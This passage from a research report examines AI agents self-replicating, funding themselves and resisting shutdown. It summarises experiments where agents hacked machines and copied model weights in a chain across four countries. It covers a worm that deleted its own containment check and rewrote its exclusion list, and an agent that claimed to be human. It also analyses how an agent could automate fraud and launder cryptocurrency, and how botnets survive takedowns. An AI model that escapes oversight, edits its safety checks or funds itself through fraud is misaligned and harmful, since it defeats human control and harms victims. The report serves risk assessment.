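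### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the stages in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They carried out over 1,000 runs. In most of these, one container held the agent and the files it was to copy. A second container ran a website with one deliberate flaw, which led to login details for the machine it ran on. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the target, extract the login details and set up a working copy there, but didn't describe the flaw.

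Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, from discovering the website to getting an answer from the copy. They tested open-weight models from the Qwen family and closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results for the first target were as follows.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
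| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months. The increase is far too large to be chance, but very little of it came from better hacking. Opus 4 gained administrator access to the target in all 36 of its runs but failed to transfer the weights in 28 of them. Opus 4.6 gained access in almost every run and transferred the weights in 35 of 36. GPT-5, like Opus 4, often failed after gaining access. It had administrator access in 45 runs and produced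 no working copy in any of them.

The newer models had improved mostly at transferring about 119 gigabytes of files and configuring the software that runs a model, which is ordinary system administration. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that the agents had carried out a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. The milestone figures support his description and also suggest that refusing to teach models about hacking would not have kept the success rate low for long.

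The Qwen results matter more for an agent that might run beyond anyone's control, because anyone can download those models. Qwen3.6-27B got administrator access in only 28 runs, but 16 of these ended with a working copy. It needs a single data-centre GPU, which costs one to two dollars an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues believe it would also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B used two GPUs and did worse. Newer models also do better than older ones of the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a copy, while its successor produced four.

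Air and colleagues stress that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, with each succeeding in 33 percent of runs. Qwen had 48 runs and GPT-5.4 had 36, so either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent, and the tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. The setups also differed. An agent running on Qwen handed the copying to a second agent so that neither would run out of room for its record of the task, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session with a different harness.

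### A chain of copies

The fifth stage, repetition, separates a self-replicating program from one that makes a single copy. To test it, Air and colleagues saved successful copies made by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, started them and gave them new targets with different flaws. The copies succeeded in 9 percent of runs against the second target and 6 percent against the third, again without refusals. If an agent and its successors had only one attempt each, all three rounds would succeed about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But a copy that could keep trying at 6 percent per attempt would average one successor for every 17 attempts, so repeated attempts could make up for the low success rate if nobody interrupted it.

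The best-known result came from a separate demonstration without containers. Air and colleagues rented four machines from different cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, and launched a new agent with the same prompt. That agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and its successor to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw, and the agents received no code for exploiting them. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped the chain, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

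This was a single chain, so it shows that the whole sequence is possible but not how often it would work. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the target's name in the prompt led to the next machine in line. The agents never had to look for a victim, and the prompt told them to pass it on.

### What the Palisade figures leave out

All the models in these experiments were ordered to replicate, so the figures measure whether they can do it, not whether they would without being told. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and its success rate is 33 percent if those runs are excluded and 15 percent if they count as failures. The higher rate better indicates what a criminal could do with an open-weight model after training it not to refuse, while the lower rate is closer to what would happen if somebody gave the unaltered model the same prompts.

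Even without retraining, models did not refuse reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 327 of 421 against the third. Air and colleagues think the name of one target triggered many of the later refusals. Models that refused could also comply if the prompt presented the job as a hacking contest or a safety test.

The targets were much easier than a real company's network. Each website had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a Guardian interview in which Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly." He agreed that this was probably the first time a model had exploited a flaw to copy itself onto a new server,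 but expected a much less frightening result on a business network with even moderate monitoring.

O'Reilly also objects that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Watkins makes a similar point about the size of models. Air and colleagues reply that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company needs ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions in general, and most intruders presumably don't move anything as large as a language model, so a model copying itself might be detected sooner.

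Their better reply is that transfers of large model files look normal on the machines able to run a copy, because companies with GPU servers move such files all the time. In some runs, agents also decided by themselves to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. To a network monitor, this would look like an employee installing a popular model. Unlike an agent that makes a full copy, one that relies on such downloads needs Hugging Face to keep hosting the file.

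The need for GPUs restricts the first stage more than any other. Few servers on the public internet have a suitable GPU, and fewer still also have a flaw that these models could exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Ladish, who directs Palisade, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His group's experiments support the claim about copying, but they didn't test whether a model could find thousands of suitable computers.

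### A worm that looked for its own targets

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test in which the AI also had to search for weaknesses. The researchers built an experimental worm at the University of Toronto around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU, and released it into an isolated network of 33 machines. The machines included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and each had a weakness common in company networks. The worm had no list of these weaknesses, so it had to explore the network, choose its targets and work out a separate attack for each one.

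Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent had seven generations. The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of its 33 machines is 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified gives the higher figure.

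Some of the copies were incomplete. A small device can't hold the model, so the copy on it was only the harness, which sent its requests to an infected machine with a GPU. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* would count only the copies that included the weights as replicas. The distinction would matter to a defender, because a copy without its own model stops working if it loses contact with every machine that has one.

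The Toronto worm also had more help than Palisade's agents, which used general-purpose harnesses. Guan and colleagues designed a harness specifically for the worm. It divided an attack into phases, stored what the worm had discovered and gave the model technical guidance when needed. They argue that small models had failed earlier tests mainly because they lacked specialist knowledge, which a harness can provide. If they are right, tests with a plain harness underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with a small model. Much of the worm's ability also came from what people had built into the harness beforehand.

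The AI-driven worm's individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded only 44 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Most failures came from badly formed code rather than a bad plan. Many copies of the worm tried independently, which made up for these failures. The worm used only publicly known weaknesses. Three of these became public after its model's training had ended, and it got information about them from security advisories during the run.

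The worm also changed its own code. It found a list of addresses that its program was supposed to leave alone and rewrote the list without being told to. Copies kept crashing on two kinds of machine because of a fault in the check that confirmed they were in the test environment, so the worm deleted the check and tried again. Containment held because the researchers had also put controls in the software that ran the simulated machines. Limits written into an agent's own files offer little protection if the agent can edit those files.

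Nobody was defending the Toronto network. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of TrustNet, says real company networks are messy, with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that get in the way. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before anyone releases a worm like this one. Other researchers have since reported complete replication. Wired reports that in Pan's recent experiments, models needed only a little prompting to break into remote systems and copy themselves there, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in Anthropic's simplified tests.

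### Open and closed weights

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate is the most widely quoted result in this research, but Opus 4.6 was copying a different model. Its own weights were on servers that Anthropic controls, where the agent couldn't reach them. Air and colleagues had instead put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the agent's machine, and Opus 4.6 installed those on the target. This produced a working Qwen agent, but Qwen succeeded only 19 percent of the time in the same test. A line of copies that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore lose most of its ability after the first generation.

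An agent running on a closed model would first have to steal the model's weights to make a true copy of itself. A customer's agent only exchanges text with the model, so no command it runs can open the weights file. It would have to break into the developer's data centre, find the file, get past encryption or limits on outgoing traffic, and then find hardware powerful enough to run a model that may be far larger than Qwen. AISI found in 2025 that models still struggled against more realistic defences around weights. Watkins doesn't think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate now, because of the resources it would need.

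An agent that runs on its developer's own network starts closer to the model's weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got as far as administrator access to some of the company's internal systems. The remaining barrier in such a case is whatever separates those systems from the ones that store the weights, and outsiders can't easily judge how strong it is.

An agent could also try to avoid the barrier by copying only its harness and having every copy send requests to the same company. Pan and colleagues left closed models out of their study for this reason. The copies would all depend on a server that the agent hadn't copied, and would all stop when the company turned it off. Installing an open-weight model, as Opus 4.6 did, removes this dependence, but the copies would be less capable. Air and colleagues also mention distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, but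 the agent would then have to train a model as well as move one.

An agent running on an open-weight model has none of these difficulties. Its weights are either on the machine it is using or available as a public download, so it doesn't need to steal them, and the copy is as capable as the original. Bengio and colleagues found that open models trail closed ones by less than a year. If that holds for this task, an open-weight model about as good at it as Opus 4.6 should exist by early 2027.

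A person would still have to start the worm. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, emphasised this in an interview published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. He said his worm could replicate once it was running, but a human had launched it.

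## Whether an agent can pay its own way, compared with automated fraud

Unless an agent steals its computing power, somebody has to pay for it, and an agent without a sponsor has to earn the money itself. Qu and colleagues, who described the levels of self-sovereign agents, express this as a break-even condition. Over a chosen period, such as a week, an agent funds itself if

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\geq\; C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}.$$

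The left side is the agent's expected revenue. The costs on the right are, in order, inference, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly 200 dollars in one week. Air and colleagues put the price of a data-centre GPU at one to two dollars an hour, so one A100, a common chip of this kind, costs 168 to 336 dollars for a full week. The agent's income would have covered the lower figure, leaving about 32 dollars for all its other costs, but would have fallen about 136 dollars short of the higher one.

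Both figures in this comparison are rough. The 200 dollars comes from a LinkedIn post and covers a single week, and a platform may well stop paying for thousands of machine-written articles once it notices them. But an agent doesn't have to rent a chip around the clock. If it rented one for only 40 hours a week, it would pay 40 to 80 dollars, plus a little for a server to store its files and restart it. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

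### Freelance work

The best evidence on whether agents could earn money lawfully online comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. At launch, the best agent met this standard in 2.5 percent of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent on the same test, the highest score so far.

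These results allow a rough test of the break-even condition. The Decoder reports a top score of 16.1 percent and values the 240 projects at 144,000 dollars in total, an average of 600 dollars each. If a client pays in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent can expect to earn 600 dollars times its success rate for each project it attempts. The Center for AI Safety also limited what each agent could spend per project, which puts an upper bound on much of the cost.

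| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 38 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 50 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 95 dollars | 150 dollars |

At the original 2.5 percent, the expected income was only 15 dollars. The Center for AI Safety chose spending limits that agents would not reach on too many projects, so average spending was probably lower than the table suggests, and some of these agents might have made a small profit. But they could also use a machine for up to 24 hours per project, with an A100 if needed, and it isn't clear that the limits covered this. Freelancing therefore seems to have gone from clearly unprofitable to somewhere near break-even in less than a year.

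However, a real freelancer also has to find clients and keep them. Even Fable 5 would have disappointed about 84 in every 100, and bad reviews and refund demands would soon have reduced its income. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job from start to finish.

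An agent could avoid most of these losses if it could tell which of its work was good enough. It could then deliver only that work, or accept only the kinds of project it does well, and earn 600 dollars while spending 150 or less. But agents are poor judges of such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent, and it overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D modelling software.

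All three models in the table are also closed, so Anthropic or OpenAI could cut off an agent that earned money with them. An agent running on an open-weight model would probably complete fewer projects.

### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests agents as managers of real businesses. Its first trial was a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. The agent lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock.

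In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

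Much of that loss came from having a physical shop. Rent is 7,500 dollars a month, or 30,000 over the four months, and the shop has three employees to pay. An agent selling online would have neither expense, so the shop is weak evidence that every business run by an agent would fail. Luna's mistakes are more relevant because they could happen in any business. It approved every request for time off, including some at such short notice that the shop had to close, and it placed large, unnecessary orders. It also offered to send a worker an advance through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account.

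The company's café in Stockholm had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) looked at its results two weeks after the agent took over. That is a very short time to judge a business, especially one whose novelty might attract customers.

None of these businesses had to meet the full break-even condition, because a sponsor supplied the computing. According to Luna's replies to Sherwood News, Andon Labs handles all of it. A model's account of its own setup isn't always reliable, but this one is consistent with the company's description of the experiment. Simulations often leave out the same cost. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent starts with 40,000 dollars, runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and is scored on its final net assets. Warehouse rent, labour, a daily fee, fines and spoiled stock reduce the score, but the cost of the agent's own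 inference does not. An agent could do well on such a test and still be unable to pay for the computing it used. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure income and running costs together.

Breaking even on average may not be enough either. With 500 dollars in reserve and an A100 running all week, an agent would last between one and a half and three weeks without income. A human owner can often borrow or use savings to get through a bad month, while an agent without a sponsor would probably lose its server. *AhaBench* (2026) tests for this in a simulated year-long vending business. The run ends early if the agent's net loss reaches 500 dollars, and the main version includes refunds, phishing messages, broken machines and late deliveries. It records whether the agent avoids bankruptcy separately from how much it earns. It also measures the largest fall from an earlier peak, which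 matters as much as the average for an agent on its own.

### Reliability over long tasks

Whether an agent can work without help for weeks depends partly on its reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks, agents lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The report concluded that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, but noted that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

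This description is now out of date for programming. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and more recent estimates by AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what its tasks can measure. The improvement is large, although this figure can't be compared directly with the half-hour one because an agent that succeeds half the time isn't reliable.

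However, a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more income. The Center for AI Safety tried to measure time horizons on the Remote Labor Index and found that the method didn't fit, because agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished other jobs in minutes that would have taken a professional hours. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do any two-day job a client offers.

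Running a business also differs from completing one long task because it requires thousands of small decisions that have to be consistent with each other for months. Luna could handle most individual messages, but before it eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, someone had to remind it of an attendance policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The likely cause is that a harness can show the model only a limited record of past events. In *AhaBench*, for example, each decision comes with at most eight summaries of recent events, and anything older reaches the model only through its effects on the business, such as the stock on the shelves. An agent would probably need a good system of notes that it consults regularly, as much as it would need a better model.

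### Identity checks

Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, citing AISI's tests from 2025. Newer models would probably do better at the simulated email and text-message checks in those tests. Checks that compare an official document with a live face are harder, because even a more capable agent has no document of its own and would have to use somebody else's or forge one.

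Qu and colleagues accept that banks will be a serious obstacle for agents, and expect them to use cryptocurrency instead. Spending from a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its key, not a legal identity. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, accepts cryptocurrency, and some cloud services are starting to. Spending money might therefore be fairly easy for an agent. Earning it lawfully is harder, because freelance marketplaces and advertising programmes usually pay a named person or company. The blog agent earned its 200 dollars through such a platform, presumably using its builder's account.

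Luna needed people for the same reason. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease and helped with permits, and the company formally employs and pays the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). An agent with a willing human partner could get past most identity checks this way, but the partner could then close the accounts.

The other way round the checks is to steal or fake an identity. Criminals already use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, audio or video) for identity theft, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An agent that used a stolen or fake identity to open a freelance account would already be committing fraud, and it would have little practical reason to prefer honest work, since fraud pays far better.

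### How people run automated fraud

People reported 20.877 billion dollars in online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, and fraud made up 85 percent of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams caused the largest losses, which IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts at 8.6 billion dollars across 72,984 complaints. That is about 118,000 dollars per complaint, enough to rent an A100 for roughly 7 to 13 years. The average overstates what a typical scam brings in, since a few people lose very large sums and many who lose a little never report it. Still, one successful investment scam could support an agent for far longer than months of blogging could.

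An investment scam usually goes through four stages.

1. **Finding victims.** The operators buy lists of phone numbers or email addresses, place advertisements, or set up attractive profiles on social media and dating sites. Software sends the opening messages, often thousands at a time.
2. **Persuading them.** Someone who replies gets weeks of friendly conversation and eventually a tip about an investment. A fake trading site shows the victim's balance rising, and may let them withdraw a small amount so that they trust it with more.
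3. **Receiving the money.** The victim sends it to a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. Cryptocurrency featured in 72 percent of the investment frauds reported to the FBI, with losses of 7.2 billion dollars, according to ASIS International.
4. **Laundering it.** The operators move the money through several accounts to hide where it came from. Many of these belong to money mules, people who pass on stolen money for a fee or because somebody has deceived them too. Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually requires an account at an exchange, which an operator or a mule has opened with identity documents.

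Operators may then return to the same victims, posing as lawyers or officials who can get the money back. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion. In one scheme, the criminals pretended to work for IC3.

Software has long handled most of the first stage, and AI can now do much of the second. Language models write messages in fluent English at any hour, and criminals use cloned voices to impersonate relatives or company executives. Voice cloning can also help in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets an employee to redirect a payment. This fraud cost $3 billion in 2025. It requires fewer victims than an investment scam but more research on each one, and agents are good at research.

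How much of this fraud already involves AI is uncertain. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in its 2025 figures and found over 22,000 complaints that mentioned it, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. For investment scams, the confirmed share was $632 million of $8.6 billion. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* takes the gap between confirmed and total losses as a sign that most victims can't tell when a scammer is using AI, and the FBI also says its figures may be too low. An undercount is plausible, but the same gap would appear if human staff still handled most of the conversations.

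Fraud still depends most on people in the last two stages, where the money has to pass through institutions that check identity. A gang can send a million messages with one program, but banks close mule accounts once victims complain, so the gang has to keep recruiting mules or buying accounts that other people have already verified.

### Which stages an agent could do alone

An agent running the same scheme would have the least trouble where software already does the work.

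| Stage | What an agent could do alone | Where it might need a person | Controls that don't depend on who runs the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding victims | Collect addresses, create profiles, send messages | Accounts that require a verified identity | Message filters, removal of fake profiles and advertisements |
| Persuading them | Hold long conversations, clone voices, build a fake trading site | Meetings in person | Calling the supposed sender on a known number, warnings before large payments |
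| Receiving the money | Accept cryptocurrency into its own wallet | Bank accounts | Delays on unusual transfers, checks that the account's name matches the payee |
| Laundering it | Move cryptocurrency between wallets and spend some of it directly | Mules and verified accounts at exchanges | Tracing of payments, identity checks at exchanges, freezing of accounts |

The first two stages demand less reliability than lawful business does, so an agent too unreliable to run a shop may still break even by running a scam. If it forgets what it told one victim, it may lose that victim, but it can carry on with the others and won't get a bad review on a freelance site. Failed attempts cost little when messages are cheap, so a fraudster can make money even if nearly every attempt fails.

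For the later stages, an agent could try to hire people. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by video call. One applicant, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, was told he wouldn't, and took the job anyway. So at least some people will accept work from an agent, although a real company guaranteed the pay of Luna's staff. A mule who believed he was processing payments for an ordinary firm might never find out that an agent had hired him.

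Keeping mules honest would be harder. A mule has the stolen money in his own account and can keep it. A gang may know where he lives and can threaten him, while an agent would have to rely on remote measures, such as sending small amounts at a time or withholding his fee until he has passed the money on. The agents in the vending and shop trials gave discounts, stock and time off to nearly anyone who asked, so mules might find such an agent easy to cheat. A criminal's agent could have better instructions, but other criminals would have a strong incentive to find its weaknesses.

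Most of the controls in the table work equally well against a person and an agent. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer doesn't need to know who sent the message that prompted it. If an employee calls a supplier on a number from an old invoice before changing the supplier's bank details, the fraud fails whether a person or a program wrote the request. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which works with banks to freeze stolen money, doesn't have to identify the thief first, but it does have to act before the money moves on. In 2025 it froze roughly $679 million, about 3 percent of that year's reported losses.

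Cryptocurrency weakens the controls on the third stage. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a wallet under the network's protocol, so no bank can freeze it or reverse the payment. This protects a gang's wallet as much as an agent's. Defenders have a better chance when the owner tries to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money or spend it at a company that checks its customers.

### Whether such an agent would differ from a fraud gang

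A victim would notice no difference between a gang and a self-funding agent, and a bank would see the same suspicious payments. However, the proceeds would pay for the agent's running costs instead of going to a person. This would matter because much of what a gang does depends on its members wanting to spend the money.

Laundering would change most. A fraudster needs ordinary money to buy a car or pay rent, so he eventually has to move what he steals through an exchange or a mule's account, where the police may be able to identify him. An agent mainly needs inference, servers and tools. If it can buy these with the cryptocurrency that victims send, it can avoid exchanges and mules, along with the identity checks that would have been its greatest difficulty. Defenders would then have to rely on the companies that sell computing for cryptocurrency. If those companies verified their customers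 or refused payments traced to known frauds, the agent would still need mules.

An agent could also run on much less money than a person needs. A single A100 costs between 8,760 and 17,520 dollars a year, which wouldn't support one person in most rich countries. The FBI received about 453,000 complaints of online fraud in 2025, with losses of over 17.7 billion dollars, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss was roughly 39,000 dollars, enough to cover an agent's computing for more than two years. An agent that aimed only to keep running could commit very few crimes, which would be hard to notice among hundreds of thousands of others. An agent that aimed at steady revenue would have no reason to stop at a few, and could spend the surplus on more copies of itself, whereas a gang's members would spend much of it on themselves.

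Gangs also break up because members quarrel over money, retire, or inform on each other for shorter sentences. The mules an agent hired could inform on it too, but they could lead the police only to its messages and a wallet. But if the agent paid a share of its income to its developer, the police could trace those payments to a person, and the agent would be a fraud business with an absent owner.

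These differences depend on an agent that can complete the whole scheme alone, and nobody has reported one. People who use agents for the first two stages already get nearly all of the speed and low cost such an agent would have. They can also open bank accounts, meet a mule in person and take over when the agent makes a mistake. While those advantages matter, gangs that use agents should earn more than an agent working alone. A lone agent would have the advantage mainly where the proceeds were too small to be worth a person's time or the risk of prison was too high.

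## Whether an agent can spread and resist shutdown, compared with botnets

An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to earn money to keep running, because the owners pay for the hardware and electricity. Botnet operators have used strangers' devices this way for more than twenty years, and police, network companies and security firms have spent much of that time trying to stop them. The history of botnets is the best available guide to how an agent would fare on the same devices.

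### How botnets spread and take orders

Mirai, the 2016 botnet of cameras and home routers, relied on central servers. It spread in a loop.

1. An infected device tried common passwords on internet addresses that it picked at random.
2. When a password worked, the device sent the address and the password to one of the operators' servers.
3. Another server logged in to the new victim and installed Mirai.
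4. The new device began its own search and stayed connected to a command server, which sent it orders to attack.

The usual order was to launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that one such attack on Sony's PlayStation Network also hit Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites. Amazon, PayPal and Twitter became unreachable for many people in the US and Europe.

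A central server makes a botnet easier to run, but police can cut off the whole network by seizing that server. Some operators therefore use peer-to-peer control, in which infected machines pass orders to one another. FritzFrog, which the security firm Guardicore made public in 2020, spread by guessing server passwords, and its infected machines shared targets and files with one another. P2Pinfect, a worm that appeared in 2023 and attacked Redis databases, also had no central command server. Both still had human operators, who used the infected machines to mine cryptocurrency.

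Kimwolf shows how large botnets can now become. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that two-thirds of its more than 2 million infections were on Android television boxes with no built-in security. Home routers normally shield such boxes by blocking incoming connections, but Kimwolf got past them through residential proxies, services that send customers' traffic through ordinary households so that it appears to come from there. Once inside a home network, it looked mainly for devices with an exposed Android Debug Bridge, a tool that gives programmers control of an Android device.

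Nobody knows Kimwolf's exact size. SecurityWeek reports that researchers saw about 12 million different IP addresses connected with it each week, but one device can use several addresses a week. The security firm Synthient cautiously estimated that it had just over 2 million devices, many of them in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia.

### What a takedown attacks

In March 2026, authorities in the US, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. US investigators seized domain names and virtual servers with help from nearly two dozen technology companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Malware often finds its command server by looking up a domain name, so whoever controls the name can redirect the infected devices to a harmless server. The US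 Justice Department said the operation was meant to disrupt the botnets' communications, to stop them from infecting more devices and launching more attacks (announcement reproduced in Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*, 2026).

An operator who loses his servers can rent others, so police also look for the operator. In May 2026, authorities arrested a 23-year-old man in Canada whom US prosecutors accuse of developing and running the Kimwolf botnet. Investigators had linked him to the botnet through internet addresses, online accounts, transaction records and messages, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026). Almost all of this evidence came from what a person does to run a business, such as taking payments and talking to partners.

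Police can also target a botnet's income. Kimwolf's operators rented out access to the infected devices. US authorities seized online services that supported 45 platforms selling DDoS attacks, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf. Closing such a platform leaves the television boxes infected, but it also leaves the botnet's operator with fewer paying customers.

Peer-to-peer botnets take longer to bring down. Sality infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years before authorities and the security firm CrowdStrike dismantled it on 31 August 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). It survived without a central server because each infected machine kept a list of other machines' addresses. CrowdStrike manipulated these lists so that the network permanently cut off its own members. Officials have not named the operator, so the takedown worked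 without an arrest.

The devices were still infected afterwards, and Kapko reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, is working with internet providers to find and clean them. Authorities occasionally remove malware themselves. In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized web domains that spread it (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). Cleaning two million boxes in private homes would be much harder. Synthient's *a broken system fueling botnets* advises owners of infected boxes to wipe or destroy them.

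Takedowns also don't fix the weakness that botnets exploit. When Synthient disclosed in January 2026 how Kimwolf was getting into homes, the botnet's spread slowed somewhat, but other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices. Losses can be temporary too. Hive Security, a security blog, claims that Kimwolf once lost 600,000 devices and was back to 2 million within days. A single blog post is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the operators already knew how to infect those devices.

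### Anthropic's experiments on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether an agent could persist on devices like these. It examined weight-based replicators, programs that would carry a model's weights and the software needed to run them from device to device. Tom's Hardware describes three main experiments.

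One concerned computing power. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each and split the model Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. The model has 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). In such a setup, each box does part of the calculation and passes its result on, until the last box produces a token (a word or part of a word). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

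Another test examined whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types, including small Nvidia developer boards, Apple computers, server processors and a gaming PC.

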